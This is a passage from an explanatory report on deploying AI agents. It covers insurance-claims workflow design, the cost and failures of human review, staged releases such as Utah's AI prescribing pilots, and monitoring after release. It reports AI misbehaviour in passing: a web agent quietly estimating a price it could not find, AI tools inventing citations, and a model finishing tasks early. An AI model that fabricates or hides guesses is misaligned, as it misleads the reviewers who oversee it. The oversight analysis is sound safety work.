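| Pay | None | Pays the account on file once, up to AUD 500 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The code checks the policy dates before the model looks at any exclusions, so a claim on a lapsed policy never depends on the model's judgement. The model then decides on exclusions twice, in separate runs. If the two decisions differ, the claim goes to a person, as do all refusals and any claim that fails a check. Once the bank confirms the payment, software fills in a standard message to Laura from the payment record, so the message can't include a payment that the insurer hasn't sent.

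The new error rate is between 1.5% and 2.1%, which is below the limit however the errors are correlated. The redesign also sends more claims to staff. If they handle 8% of claims at £6 each, the average cost of a claim rises from £0.50 to £0.98. This reduces the saving available to cover the cost of the agent's errors, so the limit falls from 3.75% to 3.51%, still well above the agent's error rate. Most of the remaining errors are in the exclusion decision, the one step that code can do little to check, so the insurer should focus its experts' time there.

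### How much freedom to give up

Vivint, an American home security company with more than two million customers, found that it should not have given some work to a model. It uses Agentforce, an agent system sold by the software company Salesforce. Salesforce's *Agentforce helps Vivint deliver seamless customer service day and night* lists troubleshooting, payments and appointments among the agents' tasks. The agents were also supposed to send customer satisfaction surveys, but did so inconsistently. According to Windows Report's *Salesforce Moves Away From LLM Use Over Enterprise AI Reliability Concerns*, Salesforce stopped leaving this to the model and set up fixed triggers that send the survey automatically. *What the “Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs” crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, a blog post that defends the change, says that the instructions to send surveys had been clear,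 and that other customers found that models began to leave out steps when given more than eight instructions.

Salesforce has since built the same division of labour into its product. Salesforce executive Madhav Thattai told Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, that the model handles conversation and flexible reasoning while fixed logic carries out the process, because "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or health care. A spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* denied that the company was backing away from language models. None of these accounts gives error rates before and after the change, so the case doesn't show how much Salesforce and its customer gained. Vivint's agents also kept most of their work.

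The main objection to tight workflows is that they are designed around the weaknesses of older models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that the software around a model contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers added resets to the software. According to Anthropic, a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the resets unnecessary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to consider what they can remove from this software as models improve.

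Anthropic earns more when customers give its models more to do, but the experiment by Schabert and Peters partly supports the objection. Fixed steps helped the weakest model but made the stronger ones somewhat less accurate. The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of the four tested, and might lose more accuracy. If a fixed sequence lowers accuracy by three percentage points, an insurer with 1,000 claims gets 30 more wrong, which costs £6,000 if each error costs £200. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied deliberately accept a trade of this kind, but they should know how much they lose by it.

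The objection is much weaker against restrictions that limit harm. Resets and step-by-step instructions make up for something the model does badly, so they lose their purpose when it improves. A payment limit or an idempotency key is still useful with an excellent model, because forms change, connections fail and criminals send false claims. A firm that adopts a new model should rerun its test cases without each restriction that makes up for a weakness, and keep only the restrictions that still improve the results. It should loosen the restrictions that limit harm much more slowly, based on the agent's record with that task. Malik applies the same rule at Microsoft, where a more capable model doesn't automatically get more autonomy.

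## Having people check the agent's work

The redesigned claims workflow still gets between 1.5% and 2.1% of claims wrong, and ordinary code can do little about most of those errors. Organisations usually rely on people to catch them. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of the deployed agents they surveyed depended mainly on human evaluation. How well human review protects customers depends on which cases reviewers see and how many errors they notice.

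### Four kinds of review

| Kind of review | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Any wrong action, before it takes effect | Those the approval request doesn't show, and those a tired approver waves through |
| Review of cases the agent marks as uncertain | Those the agent has doubts about | Confident mistakes |
| Random sampling | Common or repeated faults, including confident ones | Most individual errors |
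| Review after the fact | Those that lead to a complaint or make two records disagree | Those nobody contests |

Approving every action suits an agent that takes few actions, each with serious consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world effects, requires a person to watch while it uses sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk operations. The paper also reports that Anthropic and Perplexity see approval fatigue as a core weakness, because people who get used to the prompts start to approve without looking.

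*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a contributing factor in 105 of 290 incident reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A claims handler who sees only "Approve payment of AUD 250?" is in much the same position, and also needs to see Laura's receipt and the policy clause with the request.

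Sending people only the cases the agent is unsure about takes far less of their time, but the agent has to be unsure about the cases it is likely to get wrong. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. However good the reviewers are, they can't catch errors in cases they aren't sent. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates the review of American food-benefit payments, makes the same point about cases the AI doesn't flag, and notes that ordinary review can still find errors in them.

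Checking a random sample of claims picks up some confident mistakes but prevents few of them. If 40 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the insurer checks 5% of the claims, reviewers will see about two of the errors. The sample is more useful for measuring the error rate and exposing faults that repeat. For example, an insurer might check five of the 100 claims it handles each day, with reviewers who catch 70% of the errors they see. If a change to a form causes an error in every claim, the reviewers will almost certainly catch one the same day. If it causes an error in one claim in 50, catching the first will take about 14 days on average.

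Someone other than the reviewers should choose which pieces of the agent's work to check. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-written clinic notes (4.7%) and graded each error by the harm it could do. That sample is large enough to be useful, but if the physicians chose which notes to evaluate, its error rate could be very different from the rate across all the notes.

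Review after the fact covers every case in principle, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people overseeing agents from this distance notice individual harm late. An insurer that reconciles its accounts will find a claim it paid twice, but not one it wrongly refused if the customer gives up.

### When review pays

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of cases wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors. An uncaught error costs L, as before, and a caught one costs r to put right. Each catch therefore saves L − r, and review is worth at most

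e × d × (L − r)

per case. If *e* is 4%, *d* is 70%, L is £200 and r is £6, that is 0.04 × 0.7 × £194, or £5.43. In the earlier illustration a person could handle a whole claim for £6, so a reviewer who works through each claim from scratch costs more than the review is worth.

The £5.43 is a maximum because reviewers also overturn some correct decisions. If they overturn 1% of the correct decisions, and each mistake costs £200, the insurer loses £1.92 a claim.

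Suppose that reading a claim costs £5 and that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. The agent's 4% error rate is just above the 3.75% limit for working unattended. The table adds up the costs of handling, review and errors for 1,000 claims, 40 of which the agent gets wrong.

| Illustration: total cost per claim | Reviewers catch 70% | Reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do all the work | £8.00 | £8.00 |
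| Agent, no review | £8.50 | £8.50 |
| Agent, all claims reviewed | £8.07 | £8.84 |
| Agent, 100 uncertain claims reviewed, with 30 of the errors | £4.93 | £5.51 |
| Agent, 100 uncertain claims reviewed, with 4 of the errors | £8.46 | £8.53 |

Reviewing every claim is better than no review if reviewers catch 70% of errors and worse if they catch 60%. How well the agent's confidence predicts its errors makes a much bigger difference. If the claims it marks as uncertain contain 30 of the 40 errors, reviewing only those claims is by far the cheapest option. If the marked claims are no more likely to contain errors than the rest, the insurer would do best to leave the work with its staff. An insurer therefore needs to measure both the reviewers' catch rate and the agent's ability to identify its own errors before it chooses a kind of review.

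People can easily underestimate how long it takes to read an agent's work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a large study of an online patient portal, which found that errors and unnecessary detail in AI drafts can give physicians more editing to do.

Reviewers can also choose how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

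1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in 15. Each extra minute finds less, so at some point it costs more than it saves. If an uncaught error costs 600 minutes of work and a caught one costs ten, checking is worth starting only when the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%.

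Above that threshold, a reviewer who knows the agent's true error rate should check just long enough to bring the share of cases with an uncaught error down to 0.85%. A better agent then shortens the review but doesn't make the final work more accurate. A reviewer who trusts the agent too much does worse. In Lijo's example, the agent's error rate is above 8.5% and the reviewer believes it is a tenth of its true value. The reviewer seems to save about 12 minutes a case, but someone else loses far more time dealing with the extra errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

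### How many errors people catch

The 70% catch rate in these examples is higher than some experiments have found. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. A summary by epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 did not properly address the errors. That is a catch rate of about 25% to 35%, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. At a catch rate of 30%, reviewing a claim in the illustration would be worth £2.33 instead of £5.43.

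Training doesn't prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The group given error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. If the whole gap came from those three cases, it averaged about 29 points across them.

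Reviewers may be worst at catching a system's errors when it has just been right many times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced rated 80% and 20% correctly. All the radiologists saw the same correct run first, so the experiment can't show how much that run contributed to the drop in accuracy.

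In an experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels, and they were also less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work. There is less evidence on time pressure, though *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* warns that reviewers of clinical drafts do worse under real workflow pressure.

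Checking an agent is harder than checking a single answer, because the mistake may be many steps back. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked employees of a large technology firm to supervise a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent compared the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In a second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

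In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. Managers therefore can't judge a review by how much checking the reviewer did or how confident the reviewer is.

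Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on AI and four in which they didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, and the studies that gave experts realistic work found a much weaker effect or none. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant fabrications. They caught most of them, and doctors and AI together made fewer errors overall. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%.

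Skilled staff doing familiar work may therefore catch most errors, but the physicians in Biro's study were also experts doing a familiar task, and they missed most of the errors. An organisation can't use any of these studies to predict what share of errors its own staff will catch.

### Why reviewers miss more as errors become rarer

When an agent improves, each review is worth less because there are fewer errors to find. Reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of the errors that remain. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

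In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. The researchers told the students how common cancerous cells were in each batch. Students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells as these became rarer, and missed 51.1% of them when they made up 10% of the images. False alarms fell at the same time, so the students had become more willing to answer "normal" and hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

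If an agent's error rate falls from 4% to 1% and the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 70% to 50%, the value of review falls from £5.43 to 97p a claim. The experiments didn't test error rates below 10%, so the catch rate for a good claims agent is a guess, but nothing in the results suggests that it would rise again.

Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If each of three people has a 51.1% chance of missing an error, and they decide by majority, the chance of a miss rises slightly, to 51.6%. In Epping and colleagues' data, larger groups also missed more of the rarest cells. The insurer would do better to give a claim a second look whenever any one of the three objects. If their misses were independent, only 13% of errors would get through. In practice, reviewers who see the same stream of mostly correct work tend to miss the same errors, so the share would probably be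 higher. The insurer would also have to pay for three readings and deal with more false alarms.

### Reviews that failed

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind its rules for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. At the end of the work, Deloitte staff used AI tools to format the citations and shorten a summary of a court case. Their training had covered checking all output against source materials. Deloitte said in a letter, released by Australia's Department of Finance, that reviewers corrected some errors, but "not all were identified as part of this process".

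The published report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that don't exist. A welfare academic told a journalist, whose questions alerted the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department demanded the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Deloitte repaid it. A second review under the firm's chief risk officer corrected the citations and found errors in the court summary.

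Anyone could have found the invented books by looking up each title, without legal expertise, but evidently nobody checked them all. The department and Deloitte had discussed the risks of using AI to analyse computer code and agreed on safeguards, but the invented sources came from a formatting job after the analysis was over. They were probably easier to miss at that stage because a reviewer would expect only the layout to change.

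The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had stricter rules but a similar result. In April 2026 it apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for a motion with invented citations. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026) recounts that the firm required two training modules and told its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The motion and related filings needed about 40 corrections, though some of the errors appear to have been human. The firm said its lawyers had not followed the AI policy, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that a secondary review also missed the invented citations.

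The firm had a policy, but apparently nothing stopped a filing when someone ignored it. A program could look up every cited case and block the filing if it couldn't find one of them. It wouldn't catch misquotations of real cases, so a person would still have to compare each quotation with its source.

Reviewers also need time. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a lawyer whose brief contained invented authorities said the brief had arrived at the last minute. The judge found that this lawyer and two others had broken the professional rules, but fined only the other two.

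### What helps reviewers

Some of the best evidence is for planting errors in the work people check. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users label medical images for prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. Users also labelled images with known answers, and learned after each of these whether they had been right. When cancerous cells appeared in 50% of the known images instead of 20%, users missed fewer of them in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

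An insurer could likewise add claims with known errors to the reviewers' queue, tell the reviewers afterwards which errors they missed, and remove those claims before anything goes out. This would also measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. A false alarm costs only £6 if it leads to a second look, but much more if the reviewer can overturn a correct claim alone, so the insurer should have a second person confirm each change.

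Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped. In the same experiment, when cancerous cells made up a fifth of the known images, groups of nine who voted yes or no missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. Groups that gave probabilities missed about 9%, with false alarms of about 3%, after the researchers corrected for users' tendency to guess too low. Few claims departments could afford nine reviewers per claim, but they could ask one reviewer "how likely is this to be wrong?" at no extra cost.

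It is less clear that showing sources helps. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged answers with either this display or the ordinary one. They were right 77% of the time with the new display and 73% with the ordinary one. Going by the published averages, they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary one (3.6).

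Evidence seems to help when it makes checking easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer takes much less effort than working it out, and can increase over-reliance otherwise. A picture of Laura's receipt beside the figure of AUD 250 makes the figure easy to check, but checking three paragraphs on why an exclusion doesn't apply probably isn't much easier than working out the answer.

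Sources can't show what the agent left out, however. If the agent omits an allergy from a clinical note, everything the reviewer reads may still be correct. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a system that lists the facts in a consultation and checks the note for each one. The system flagged only 25% of notes with an omission, though it caught 40% of the most serious omissions and raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of complete notes. Each flag named the missing fact, so a doctor could check it in seconds.

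Reviewers are also less likely to over-rely on an agent if they decide before seeing its answer, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before receiving an AI's advice. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the West Point military academy did so 3.9% of the time. However, a reviewer who decides first has to repeat most of the agent's work, so an insurer might reserve this method for its random sample and its most expensive claims.

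Reviewers get tired, which is a reason to limit how much they are sent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. In the earlier illustration, if a reviewer checks only the 100 uncertain claims and catches 70% of the 30 errors in them, the insurer stops 21 errors. If the reviewer has to check all 1,000 claims and, being tired, catches only 40% of the 40 errors, the insurer stops 16 and pays for ten times as much reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends managing reviewers' workload and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed with the AI, to find out whether they are rubber-stamping. Rotating reviewers between kinds of work is another common suggestion, but none of these experiments tested it.

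### A stopgap or a lasting part of the work

One argument for seeing human review as a stopgap is that checking stops being worth its cost once an agent makes few enough errors. If reading a claim costs £5 and reviewers catch 70% of errors, checking every claim on the £200 task is worthwhile only while the agent's error rate is above 3.7%. The redesigned workflow's error rate is already below that. Where an error costs £5,000, checking is worthwhile until the rate falls to about 0.14%, which a good enough agent could also achieve. Lijo accepts this but adds that an organisation must show its agent is reliable enough before it stops checking. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold takes 352 checked cases without an error.

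By contrast, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect user review to remain critical even as models improve. Besides catching mistakes, review lets people decide what they want, which they often do only when they see a result. In one case, an aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted three different calculations. A more accurate agent couldn't have known which to use, though it could have asked. Insurers face similar choices, such as whether to pay a loyal customer whose claim falls just outside the policy.

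Both views are right, but about different work. The insurer should stop reading every routine claim for mistakes once this costs more than it saves, and the evidence on rare errors suggests that it will no longer work well by then. People should keep making the decisions that depend on what the organisation or the customer wants for longer, and these are a better use of an experienced handler's day. The insurer should also keep checking a random sample of claims, because otherwise it wouldn't know if a new form or a new model had pushed the error rate back up. At £5 a reading, checking one claim in 20 adds an average of 25p to the cost of each claim.

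## Releasing an agent in stages and watching it afterwards

An agent that does well on 300 past claims may still do badly on this week's if a storm has caused unfamiliar damage or somebody has changed a form. An organisation can limit the harm by handing over live work gradually. Before starting, it should decide what results would justify giving the agent more work and what would justify taking work back.

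### Four stages

**Shadow running** comes first. The agent processes live claims, but its decisions do not take effect. Staff decide the same claims as usual, without seeing the agent's results, and the insurer compares the two sets of decisions. Suppose they differ on 30 of 1,000 claims, and experts find that the agent was wrong on 18 of the 30. The agent and the staff may also have made the same mistake on some of the other 970. If experts check 200 of those at random and find one mistake, the best estimate is about five mistakes in the 970, which brings the agent's estimated total to about 23.

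That estimate is rough, because one mistake in 200 is consistent with a rate as high as 2.8%. At that rate, there would be 27 shared mistakes and a total error rate of 4.5%, above the 3.51% limit for the redesigned claims workflow. The insurer should therefore check more of the agreed claims before it moves to the next stage.

Shadow running works poorly for agents that hold conversations, because a customer who is talking to a clerk can't also answer the agent's questions. It also can't show what customers do after the agent acts, such as phoning to ask where the money is.

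In the next stage, **staff use**, the agent prepares each decision and a claims handler approves or changes it. The insurer measures how long this takes and how often handlers make changes. If handlers start making fewer changes, the agent may have improved or the handlers may have stopped looking closely. The insurer can plant claims with known errors to help tell which.

**A small share of live cases** then goes to the agent alone, within its payment limits. The insurer should pick these claims at random from the types the agent may handle. It can compare complaints and repeat calls about them with those about claims that staff handled in the same weeks. If the agent got only the easy claims, or worked only in a month without storms, it would look more reliable than it is.

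**Wider release** follows in steps, one type of claim at a time.

| Illustration: stage | Evidence needed to move on | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | At most 25 errors in 1,000 claims, none of them severe | A failed sample: fix the agent and test it on new claims |
| Staff use | Final decisions are at least as accurate as before and take less time | Handlers miss too many planted errors |
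| 5% of live claims | For eight weeks, sampled errors stay within the limit, and complaints and repeat calls are no higher than for staff | One severe error, or an unusual number of errors in a week's sample |
| Wider release | The same measures hold at 25% and then 50% of claims | The same, or a new model |

The threshold of 25 errors in 1,000 claims comes from the limit. An agent with a true error rate of 3.51% would have less than a 5% chance of making 25 or fewer errors, while one with a true rate of 2% would pass about nine times in ten.

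An organisation can reverse a release only if somebody has the authority to order it and enough staff remain to do the work. An insurer that dismisses its claims handlers on the day it releases the agent more widely loses its main protection if the agent performs badly.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that allows an AI system from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that physicians would oversee the system in three stages. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

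ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
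- After that, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

If physicians found no errors in the first 100 cases, the state could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3%. If they found none in 500, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and lower the limit only slightly further, to 0.5%.

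Meeting the condition about serious adverse events is only limited evidence that the AI is safe. In the first stage, physicians stop any dangerous prescription they notice, so an absence of harm could be due to them as much as to the AI. In the second stage, the AI acts first, but there are too few patients to reliably reveal rare harms. If it seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be a 61% chance of no such harm among 500 patients. Eight weeks may also be too short for some harms to appear.

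The agreement condition screens out poor systems better. With 100 patients, the 95% standard allows up to five disagreements. If physicians would agree with a system 90% of the time in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of passing. The chance is 92% for a system at 97%, but still about 29% for one at 93%.

Physicians can also agree with the AI when it is wrong, because they review a prescription it has already written, and reviewers who see a suggestion first tend to go along with it. Shadow running, in which physicians wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's, would give better evidence. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Without the error rate and an account of who decided the right answers, those tests can't replace the live results.

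In the third stage, physicians review 10% of prescriptions, so the chance that they see a faulty one depends on how many patients sign up. If the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a fault makes 2% of them wrong, there is an 87% chance that the sample of 100 includes at least one wrong prescription. With 200 prescriptions a month, the sample is 20 and the chance falls to 33%. While the service is small, reviewing a fixed number of prescriptions each month would be safer than reviewing a fixed percentage.

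These weaknesses matter less for acne than they would elsewhere. Fadul said the AI handles only topical treatments (creams and gels) and passes anything else to clinicians. Patients check in weekly and can message a physician at any time. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the arrangement to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal, and requires all parties to sign any amendment. Fadul hopes to eventually offer the service to patients aged 13 and over, but results from adults would be incomplete evidence for extending it to minors.

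### The earlier pilot for renewals

Utah had already tried a similar approach with Doctronic, whose AI has handled requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. The patient photographs an old label or pill bottle, and the AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It can't start a new treatment or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases of this scheme, which differs from the other in some important ways.

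| | Nolla: new acne prescriptions | Doctronic: renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Review of every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later sample | 10% a month | 5–10% a month |
| Range of drugs | Topical acne treatments | About 190 drugs |
| Condition for moving on | 95% agreement and no serious adverse events | Named measures, with no pass marks |

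Doctronic's phases cover more patients but also far more kinds of decision. Its drug list ranges from vitamin D to apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. If such drugs made up 2% of renewals, about five of the first 250 patients would be taking one. Five correct decisions are consistent with an error rate of up to 45%, so even a first phase with no errors would provide almost no evidence about the renewals where mistakes are most dangerous.

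One solution is to count each class of drug separately. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the scheme this way, with clinicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class. However, the agreement sets the total at 250 patients. It lists nine classes, so counting by class would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals.

Accounts of the second phase differ too. The agreement requires physicians to review all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10%. Finding no errors in 1,000 cases would put the error rate below about 0.3%, while finding none in a sample of 100 would only put it below about 3%.

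#### What the first five months showed

Utah released the first results of its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

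A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had queried. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The second review could only raise the approval rate from 91%, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had approved, some of which a second physician might have queried. Even so, the second physician overruled about two thirds of the queries, so many of them probably reflect differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI.

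A third way to count also treats an escalation that a physician considers unnecessary as a disagreement. By this count, the AI and the first physician agreed on 72% × 91% + 28% × 69%, or about 85% of cases. The system would miss a 95% threshold like Nolla's on two of the three counts and meet it on the other. Whoever sets such a threshold therefore has to say, before the results come in, which disagreements count.

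A single agreement rate is a poor basis for a decision because too much caution and too little have different consequences. An unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a physician's time, whereas a wrong renewal may harm a patient. In its data sheet, the state calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. Doctronic looks up the patient's latest prescription through an electronic network, which would reveal a changed dose but not, for example, a new kidney problem. If the patient forgot to mention the kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both approve the renewal, and the pilot would record this as agreement. The state considered making access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The reviewing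 physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review.

#### Whether the stages were enough

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that a renewal requires clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. They had also learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Officials refused, replying in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase.

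The reply is reasonable for the first phase, provided the physicians review carefully. The board's worry is stronger for the later phases, because the agreement sets no threshold for harm, or for agreement between the AI and physicians, that would allow or prevent the move to them. So far the state has been cautious in practice. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. In analyses that Doctronic supplied to the state, the disagreements between its AI and clinicians carried minor-to-moderate risk at worst. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, and state officials had set up a working group with the board.

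The state can modify or cancel the pilot, but the review protocol describes only how to advance from one stage to the next. It would be safer if it also included an automatic step back. For example, after one serious error with a drug, all drugs in its class could again require approval before issue.

### When the wrong measure looks good

A firm can also release an agent too quickly because it is tracking the wrong measure. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service roles after introducing a voice bot, an automated phone-answering system. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It said that its assessment had not adequately considered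 all the relevant business factors, and that the roles weren't redundant.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose customers made 20,000 calls a week before the bot was introduced, and demand has since risen by 1,500 for other reasons. The bot ends 2,000 calls without involving a person, but 1,000 of those customers call again and insist on speaking to someone. Staff now answer 20,500 calls a week, 500 more than before.

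The most useful measures for a decision about jobs would have been the number of calls staff answered, how long customers waited and how much overtime staff worked, all of which the bank would have had. If staff were working overtime, the bot had not yet freed 45 people.

To help explain why, the bank could have counted how many customers called again within a week of the bot ending their call. It could also have sent a random tenth of callers straight to staff, as it did before the bot, and compared the two groups. If both groups called more often than the year before, demand had risen. If only the bot's customers did, the bot was failing to solve their problems. The reversal shows that the bank cut the jobs before it had good evidence that it could do without them. It doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, or that the bot gave wrong answers.

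The system for network faults that Malik describes at Microsoft is a better example to follow. It switched to fixed code for one kind of fault at a time, could switch back when that code broke, and still cut costs sharply. Success was easier to judge in Microsoft's case, because engineers can tell whether a network fault has cleared, whereas a caller who hangs up may be satisfied or may have given up.

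### Watching an agent after release

No single measure catches every kind of fault, so an organisation needs several.

**Errors in a random sample** are the most direct measure, because somebody who knows the work decides whether each case was right.

Escalations are easy to count, and their number can change the same day something breaks. A sudden rise often means that a form or database has changed. A fall also needs an explanation, even if it looks like progress. If Doctronic's AI went from escalating 28% of cases to 15%, it might have become better at identifying the cases it could handle, or it might have stopped detecting the difficult ones.

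**Complaints** show which errors customers care about, but they arrive late and miss people who don't know that they have lost anything.

Repeat contacts usually arrive sooner than complaints and in greater numbers. An insurer can count how many customers ask about the same claim again within two weeks, and compare claims handled by the agent with those handled by staff.

#### A simple control limit

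All these figures vary by chance, so a manager needs a rule for deciding when a bad week is bad enough to act on. Factories have long used control limits for this. If the normal error rate is p and reviewers check n cases a week, a common upper limit is

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

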